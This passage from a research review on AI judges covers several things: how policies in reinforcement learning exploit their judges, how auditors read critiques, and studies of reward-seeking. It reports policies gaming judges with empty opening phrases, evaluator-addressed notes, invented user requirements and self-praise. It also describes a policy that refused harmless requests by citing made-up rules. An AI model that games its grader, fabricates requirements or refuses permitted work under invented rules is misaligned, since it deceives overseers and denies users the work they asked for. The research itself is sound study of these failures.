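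The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and tested nine forms of help, each with about 70 people.

Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy: people who saw search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the AI's rating was correct, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the rating was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not significant.

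Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings increased both the gains and the losses. People were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when the AI was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A critique that comes with a verdict resembles this last form of help. An auditor might do better with only the relevant quotations from the two answers, without the judge's interpretation. A hidden preference could still influence which passages the judge quotes, but the auditor could read them without knowing which answer the judge preferred.

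The best form of help also changed as people gained experience. By the last round, people working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. Critiques that help new auditors may therefore hinder them once they have more experience.

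### Checking an answer after seeing the AI's choice

The audit example assumed that an auditor who checks the answers catches 70% of wrong verdicts. That may be optimistic if the auditor has already seen the verdict. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people's tendency to favor information that supports what they already believe. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

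In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research. After their research, participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

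The list of suggested questions did not help, even though experts thought some of them were useful. For each of GPT-4's wrong answers, the experts judged that at least one question was likely to steer a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half were.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, three of which it had originally answered correctly. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but this half moved less toward the AI's answer than the other half did, and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirmation.

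Two-sided arguments have had mixed results. They led to the lowest false trust in Palod and colleagues' study and may have helped Recchia and colleagues' participants resist wrong answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, people did no better or worse with a pair of opposing AI arguments than without help.

Given the research on confirmation bias, auditors could assess the two answers themselves before they see the verdict or the critique, then compare their choice with the judge's. This prevents the judge's argument from shaping their first impression, though it does not make a difficult answer easier to check.

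### Persuasive writing in two-sided arguments

The two sides of an argument can also be unequal. In debate, a proposed method of AI oversight, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rhetoric can weaken this advantage.

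The researchers had language models write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they had one side use a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment: repeating an early claim, arguing at greater length, using technical jargon or committing logical fallacies. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a suspect.

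The techniques moved people's choices toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only debates that shifted the choice of at least one of six AI models, so typical uses of these techniques may be less effective.

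Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a manipulative technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have helped them resist it, but people who already doubted an argument may also have been more likely to call it biased.

A judge's critique can be unequal in the same way, discussing both answers but giving a longer or more technical defense of the one the judge chose. An auditor should therefore not be reassured just because a critique covers both sides. The participants' written explanations suggest that focusing on physical evidence works better. Those who did so chose the right suspect 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

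In the debates, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an effect of order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

### AI models as auditors

People can't read millions of critiques, so a developer might have another AI model audit the judge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how AI overseers react to elaborate accounts of another model's work. Five overseer models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and in each of these cases the overseer had a customer review that revealed the problem.

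The researchers kept each recommendation and its evidence the same and changed only the account of how an assistant had reached it. Some overseers saw no account, and others saw a short or a detailed one. The most elaborate version added a statement that the assistant had double-checked one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion the restaurant failed to meet.

The overseers still rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations, whichever version of the account they saw. But when the reviews did not name the restaurants, the overseers also rejected 60% of correct recommendations with the most elaborate account, up from 39% with no account. The increase varied greatly between overseers. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%.

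Chen and colleagues interpret this result using signal detection theory, which treats an observer's ability to tell good work from bad separately from the amount of doubt the observer needs before rejecting work. The elaborate accounts hardly affected the AI overseers' ability but made them readier to reject work. In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations instead led human participants to accept more answers. Those participants couldn't check the answers, whereas the overseers had the evidence, so the opposite results may not reflect a difference between people and AI.

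False rejections can make an AI auditor impractical. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 verdicts in the audit example, the AI would catch nearly all 100 wrong ones. But it would also reject 351 correct verdicts without an elaborate account, or 540 with one, and a person would have to review them all. The main difficulty with an unfaithful critique is detecting a bias that leaves no visible evidence, and the study does not show how well overseers would do this.

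The overseers' own stated reasons also need checking. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, the overseers wrongly rejected 592 correct recommendations. In about 60% of these cases, or roughly 355, they explained that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint but reduced wrong rejections by only 250, to 342. The missing names were therefore a real cause, but the overseers would probably have rejected about 100 of these 355 recommendations anyway. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons would have overestimated how much adding the names would help.

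## How a model in training learns to exploit its judge

A policy can learn to exploit its judge without understanding how the judge works. It writes thousands of answers during training, and a few of them contain a flawed pattern by chance, such as an assurance that the answer is correct in place of the working. If the judge accepts some of these answers, the next update makes the pattern slightly more common. This gives the judge more chances to accept the pattern and the algorithm more chances to reinforce it.

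### Why hard prompts favor exploitation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). If the judge accepts a share q of them, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). GRPO subtracts the average from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it. For an accepted answer, it is

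(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

| Accepted answers in the group | q | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 2.47 | -0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 1.62 | -0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 0.94 | -0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 3/4 | 0.54 | -1.62 |

Suppose one of the eight answers is an exploit and the judge accepts it. On a hard prompt, where the seven honest attempts all fail, q is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy prompt, where the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 3/4 and the advantage is about 0.54. Each of the five correct answers gets the same advantage as the exploit, so the policy mainly learns to solve the problem.

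Failed exploits are also penalized less on hard prompts. A rejected exploit has an advantage of -0.35 when the judge accepts only one correct answer, compared with -1.62 when it accepts six. Training on hard prompts therefore does little to discourage an exploit that succeeds only occasionally.

### A training run that collapsed into empty phrases

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that this loop came to dominate. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became little more than opening phrases that announced a solution without giving one. The judge consistently marked these answers correct.

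The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, including punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. The paper also lists o1 and Claude 4 among the vulnerable models, but both averaged below 1% on this dataset. On a second dataset of general reasoning questions, o1 accepted one opening phrase 10.8% of the time.

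Larger judges were often easier to fool. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was fooled an average of only 9.0% of the time on the first dataset. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, possibly because a capable judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference. Asking judges to reason before answering, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably help.

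Zhao and colleagues trained new judges to reject such responses. They added 20,000 examples to an existing dataset of 160,000 graded answers. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a model-written solution and was labeled incorrect. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten empty responses. It also agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

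The added examples account for only part of the improvement. A judge trained on just the original 160,000 answers accepted the responses an average of 0.1% of the time on the first dataset, although it accepted some of them about 11% of the time on the second. A 32-billion-parameter version of the new judge still accepted one response 5.1% of the time on the second dataset. These tests also used a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and any that the judge accepts can start the loop again.

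### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Testing a judge for flaws does not show which ones a policy will find, because the judge may always accept some worthless response that the policy never writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines a pattern's "exposure" as how often the policy produces the pattern before training, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

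The policies wrote 256 answers in each training step, so the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern per step is 256 times its exposure. Suppose a common pattern appears in 4% of a policy's answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Training would then reward 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1, examples per step. If a rare pattern appears in 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the number is only about 0.7. The rare pattern would rank as the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone, but training would reward the common one over four times as often.

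The experiments used a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and math problems with whole-number answers. Each judge saw the reference answer. A separate rule-based checker, which had no effect on the reward, recorded whether the policy's answers were correct. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless response, such as random characters, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the judge.

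The policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, far too rarely for the loop to start, so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, of which about a quarter were instances of the 14 patterns and the rest were its own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, with a different rate in each of three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

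The researchers calculated every pattern's exposure before training, then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each with seven judges. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs used policies with no planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

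Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares three measures for predicting which pattern they would exploit. For the core runs, the last column gives the probability that each measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was exploited first | Probability of ranking an exploited pattern higher |
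|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate alone was good at separating exploited patterns from the rest, but exposure was much better at identifying which pattern the model exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

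A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, while the model it was trained from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted two of the worthless patterns far more often.

Six further runs tested exposure more directly by planting only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher frequency or the higher false-positive rate. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. In one pair, the judge accepted the higher-exposure pattern 61% of the time and the other 90% of the time, but the policy produced the higher-exposure pattern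 several times as often.

### Difficulty and later exploits

All 12 of the main runs in which the policy exploited its judge used hard problems, as expected from the advantage formula. The original policy solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for part of the difference in exploitation.

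Exposure leaves out how often the judge accepts the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated a second score from a pattern's expected advantage, which is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where f is the pattern's false-positive rate and q is now the share of all answers that the judge accepts. If f is 60%, the result is 1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but about -0.1 when it accepts 65%. The same flaw therefore grows on hard problems and shrinks on easy ones. Multiplied by the pattern's frequency, this score separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did (0.993 compared with 0.974).

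The formula also helps explain why one exploit can replace another. As the first exploit spreads, q approaches the judge's acceptance rate for it, and the exploit's advantage shrinks toward zero. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then spread, if the policy still produces it. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first exploited pattern had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. A high false-positive rate can therefore matter later in training even when it doesn't determine the first exploit.

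The 12 runs with exploitation each started from one of three fine-tuned versions of the same small policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. The planted patterns were far more common than they would naturally be, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show how a pattern spreads once a policy produces it reasonably often, but not how often a policy would discover one on its own.

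A judge's preference for confident or unnecessarily long answers is a different kind of flaw. Policies already write such answers, so they don't have to discover this exploit. But these answers may also be correct, which makes the judge's false-positive rate harder to define for long answers than for random characters.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes exploitation in a more open-ended task, investigating other AI models for hidden behaviors. When the researchers rewarded each investigation on its own, the model they were training learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were less prone to this exploitation. The researchers also had to include harmless models among the targets to keep false alarms rare.

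### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Two equally accurate judges can differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. Suppose a policy solves 20% of its problems, and each judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. Both judges give the right verdict 84% of the time and accept 36% of all answers.

If a judge makes its mistakes at random, the wrong answers it rewards have nothing in common, so the updates they cause mostly cancel out over many prompts. The policy can raise its average reward only by solving more problems. Random errors slow training but do not push the policy toward a particular flaw.

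The other judge accepts any wrong answer that ends with a confident sentence, and one in five wrong answers already does. If the policy learns to add such a sentence every time, the judge will accept all its answers, even though only 20% are correct.

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only if the error depends on something the policy can put in many different answers, such as a confident ending. A judge at temperature 0 might misread one unusual problem the same way every time, but the policy can't use that error on other problems. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge can remove random errors, but a judge that favors confident endings will usually do so in every run.

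### Inconsistent scores and circular preferences

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its choice between them. Cases in which the judge scores two answers equally but prefers one, or scores them differently but declares a tie, also count as conflicts. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs had such conflicts.

The other kind of contradiction involves three or more answers. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or it may call A and B equal and B and C equal, yet prefer A to C. The researchers found at least one such contradiction in 15.22% of the sets of answers they tested.

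Both figures include some inconsistencies that are not serious misjudgments. On a five-point scale, a judge has to give many unequal answers the same score. Most of the contradictions among three answers involved ties. A judge that can't detect small differences may reasonably call A and B equal and B and C equal, but still notice the larger difference between A and C. The researchers' standard procedure also records a tie whenever reversing the order of the answers changes the judge's choice, so sensitivity to order can produce contradictory ties.

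Wang and colleagues reduce these inconsistencies by using more of the information in the judge's output. For single answers, they use a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For comparisons, one of their methods adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders of the answers. Their approach cut score conflicts to 14.89% and contradictions among several answers to 4.40%.

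A judge can be consistent and still be exploitable. A judge that always chose the longer answer, and scored answers by length, would have no circular preferences and no conflicts between its scores and comparisons, yet a policy could easily exploit it. Inconsistent judges may be exploitable too, if their inconsistencies hide an average preference for something the policy can produce.

Finer scores could make a small bias more influential under GRPO. Suppose a judge would give all eight answers in a group a 4 on a five-point scale, but a finer method gives the longest 4.1 and the others 4.0. The longest answer then has an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. This follows from GRPO's formula, but finding out how much it matters in practice would require a training run.

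### Policies that follow what they believe the grader rewards

The exploitation described so far needs only chance and reinforcement. A policy might also form beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs (such as a judge), and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change.

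A policy that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, the model might have inferred that its developers or users wanted the same thing.

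The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference (points) |
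|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so the documents that said the grader rewards honesty produced most of the difference. The late version behaved honestly when it believed this would be rewarded, even though the same documents said the developers' leadership preferred task completion.

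The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the preferences of users or developers. Their choices between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

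This effect may not be general. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 results also do not show that policies form equally strong beliefs about judges that assess essays or advice, because the grader in the invented documents checked code.

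If policies do form such beliefs about judges, exposure before training would be a less reliable guide, because it treats a pattern's frequency as a fixed starting point. A reward-seeking policy could produce a pattern more often as soon as it inferred that the judge would accept it. Repairs might also be less effective. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behavior may change only what the policy believes the grader rewards in that setting and leave its tendency to follow the grader unchanged.

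### Why such traits spread

Several reports from late 2026 describe reinforcement learning in evolutionary terms. Answers that earn more reward leave more "descendants" in the policy's later outputs, so their traits spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts a behavior's growth from two measurements made before reinforcement learning: how common the behavior is, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The report uses a replicator equation, in which a behavior's log-odds change in proportion to this reward advantage. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of answers that show the behavior to answers that don't. With one constant fitted to a single run, the method's predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The method also predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different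 rewards.

A simple replicator equation and exposure both combine a pattern's frequency with its reward, but they imply different timing for rare patterns. Under the equation, halving a rare pattern's starting frequency delays its spread by a fixed number of steps. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, halving a pattern's exposure roughly doubled the time before exploitation began. The policy usually had to collect a few hundred rewarded examples first, and it collected them more slowly when the pattern was rarer.

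A trait can also spread because it accompanies something the judge rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simulation with GRPO, where the reward depends on the quality of an action. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. So if answers grow longer during training, the judge may favor length itself or detail that usually makes answers longer.

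Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that change how common a trait is. The researchers want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

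One proposed cause of reward-seeking is variety in training. A trick that works on one judge may fail on another, whereas working out what the current judge rewards can earn reward across many tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that reward-seeking reasoning can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. This is a hypothesis about real training, but it suggests that adding more tasks and judges could remove narrow exploits while encouraging a more general one.

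### What unfaithful critiques add

Because training uses only the verdict, a policy is rewarded for a wrong verdict in its favor whether or not the critique is faithful. The judge in the 2025 collapse only had to answer yes or no, and Lyu and colleagues predicted exploitation without considering the judges' stated reasons.

Unfaithful critiques can still add to the harm by misleading the people who read them. They may delay the discovery of an exploit or lead developers to fix the wrong problem.

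An exploit can spread quickly while critiques look normal. Suppose, using invented rates, that a pattern follows the replicator equation and rises from 1% of answers to 50% in 100 steps. At step 50, it appears in about 9% of answers, so an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen critiques has about an 85% chance of seeing at least one for an answer with the pattern. If that critique gives the pattern as the reason for the verdict, the auditor has an early warning, though they could overlook it. If it praises accuracy instead and the auditor notices nothing until step 150, the pattern will be in about 91% of answers.

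The size of this effect depends on how easily developers can detect the exploit without the critique. In the 2025 run, they could see that answers had shrunk to a few words. When a task has reference answers, developers can also compare the judge's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. Critiques matter more when a task has no reference answers and the exploited answers still look reasonable, as with advice that becomes steadily longer or more confident. The best measurements of exploitation come from math problems, which have reference answers, so they cover the cases where developers depend least on critiques.

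An unmentioned cue is dangerous in training only if the policy can produce it. For example, a policy can make its answer longer, but it can't control whether the answer appears first or second in a comparison. Auditors could therefore prioritize cues that the policy controls and already produces often.

A misleading critique can also lead a developer to fix the wrong flaw. If a judge favors long answers but cites thoroughness in its critiques, a developer might add a more precise definition of thoroughness to the prompt, which would not address the preference for length. Some of these fixes could make the problem worse. When Tapwal and colleagues asked judges to consider four named criteria, labels affected the verdicts more than they had under the ordinary prompt.

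Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of a repair by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had originally. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the policy exploited a different pattern.

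These repair experiments support only part of the argument, because the researchers chose which pattern to block and no misleading critique was involved. The experiments also show a limit of faithful critiques. A developer could learn from one which pattern caused a verdict, but not how often the policy produces that pattern or which pattern will replace it once it is blocked.

Experiments have directly shown that policies exploit judges' errors and, in cue tests, that critiques often omit what changed a verdict. The claims that these omissions delay detection and misdirect repairs are inferences from those results and from studies of how people read explanations.

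Because the policy's training doesn't depend on the critiques, researchers could test both claims with a single recorded training run. One group of auditors would see critiques that name the exploited feature, and another would see critiques that give plausible but false reasons for the same verdicts. A third group would see the answers and verdicts without critiques. The researchers could record when each group raised an alarm and which flaw it proposed to fix. If the groups performed equally well, unfaithful critiques would add little to the harm that the wrong verdicts already cause.

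## Exploitation of judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before scoring gives auditors more text to read. The reasoning might also make the judge harder to exploit, because it could help the judge detect empty or manipulative answers. Tests with fixed answers partly support this. But when researchers trained policies against reasoning judges, one policy learned to deceive both its own judge and two larger models.

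### Tests with fixed answers

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less easily swayed by biasing cues than judges that did not reason. Judges fine-tuned for evaluation tended to be more easily swayed than general-purpose models.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took the worse of two answers, added a note addressed to the evaluator, and counted how often the note reversed a correct verdict. It did so 2.3% of the time with GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 1.1% with GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 0.4% with Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The rate was 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that answered without reasoning.

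However, a judge did not need to reason to resist the note. Among 14 typed decision models, which write no text, the note's success rate ranged from 0% to 49%. The note was also fixed in advance, whereas a policy's answers change during training.

### Training policies against both kinds of judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge in actual training. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, as a "gold standard" whose scores they treated as correct. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

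The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold standard's thinking text and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's. The prompt told every judge to return only a score, so the only explanation an auditor could read would be a reasoning judge's thinking text.

The researchers then used these judges to train three small models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy's reward came from one judge. The gold standard had no effect on the reward, but it periodically scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts during training.

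Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. Penalizing the policy for drifting too far from its original behavior did not prevent it either.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also received nearly the maximum score from their own judges, but the gold-standard judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the training had worked. Comparing the training judge's scores with a second judge's is a common way to detect reward hacking, but here the comparison showed no sign of it.

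### What one policy had learned

A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, learned to refuse harmless requests, invent rules that prohibited them, and praise its own refusals. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. The gold standard gave this answer a 9. In its thinking text, it treated the rule as real, called the refusal correct, and concluded, "There's no adversarial content." Its prompt had told it to check for adversarial content and to rate any answer containing it as very poor.

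The researchers changed the format, content and structure of the gold standard's prompt and added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model instead of scoring it on its own. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's "hard prompts", which include software engineering and math problems, it scored 39.1%.

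Liu and colleagues did not get the same performance from policies based on the other two models, so the most striking result depends partly on the starting model. They also did not have people rate the answers, but a refusal is useless to someone who wanted an essay, and an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have become a better writer than Gemini 2.5 by learning to refuse.

### A faithful critique with a false premise

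The researchers also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1's critique of one of its answers shows how the deception worked.

The user had asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every 10 seconds. The policy supplied a script, then added its own requirements and presented them as the user's. These requirements specified the answer's headings and final word, and also that the script be exactly the one the policy had written, which no competing answer could have satisfied.

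The benchmark's prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it has received, which should make it less dependent on those two. But the answer GPT-4.1 wrote followed the invented requirements and reproduced the policy's script. The judge then listed the requirements as the user's, faulted the competing answer from o3-mini for ignoring them, and declared the policy's answer significantly better.

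The reason given in this critique is that the policy's answer met the requirements. That may well be why the judge chose it, in which case the critique is faithful. But the critique is still unsound, because the user never set those requirements.

An unfaithful critique, by contrast, can describe the user's request accurately but leave out the real reason for the verdict. This would have happened if GPT-4.1 had chosen the policy's answer because it contained repeated claims that it was correct, but had written that the script was easier to use.

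Both critiques would mislead an auditor who read nothing else. The one with the false premise gives the real reason for the verdict, but the auditor would think the user had asked for those headings. An auditor who read the unfaithful critique would understand the request but be wrong about what the judge rewards.

The invented requirements and the self-praise also require different checks. An auditor can read the user's original message, which in this case was one sentence long, and see that the requirements were invented. To discover that self-praise had decided the verdict, the auditor would have to remove the praise and run the judge again.

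Researchers using a cue test could miss the false premise. The critique discussed the invented requirements at length, so they would record the cue as acknowledged. They would also need to check whether the critique identified where the requirements came from.

A critique can rest on a false premise and also be unfaithful. GPT-4.1 also wrote that the policy's answer included no extra information, although the answer contained long stretches of repetition and self-praise. If these also influenced the verdict, the critique had both faults. The published example does not show whether they did, because the researchers did not remove each part of the answer in turn.

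### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges to find out why the gold standard gave such high scores to policies trained with reasoning judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The last column describes how the gold standard scored the policies trained with that judge.

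| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold standard's thinking | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold standard's thinking | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
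| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High |

Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold standard's thinking text, led to the same kind of reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. Rubrics written by the gold standard for each prompt raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement but did not prevent the hacking. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter judges' thinking text averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

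As in the experiments on exposure, the judges' performance on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it ended up with low gold-standard scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results.

Liu and colleagues suggest that access to the gold standard's reasoning gives judges more detailed supervision than scores alone. That may be true, but the deceptive answers suggest another explanation. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably shares its blind spots, so an answer that deceives one is likely to deceive the other. Policies trained with the other judges may have exploited flaws in those judges that gpt-oss-120b did not share, which would explain why it gave their answers low scores. If so, the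 high scores in the last two rows show that the exploit also worked on the gold standard, not that the judge was more robust.

The results show that reasoning judges can delay exploitation. Policies took longer to reach high rewards with the medium-effort judge than with the low-effort one. With the smallest judges, at 1.7 billion parameters, policies also improved more slowly when the judge reasoned than when it didn't, and their scores from the gold standard fell less.

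The delay gives developers more time to inspect answers. But if they stop training once the scores look good, they may never see what a policy would have learned later. They would also need to read the answers rather than rely on the judge's thinking text, which in the published example repeated the policy's false account of the rules.

### When a new instruction worked

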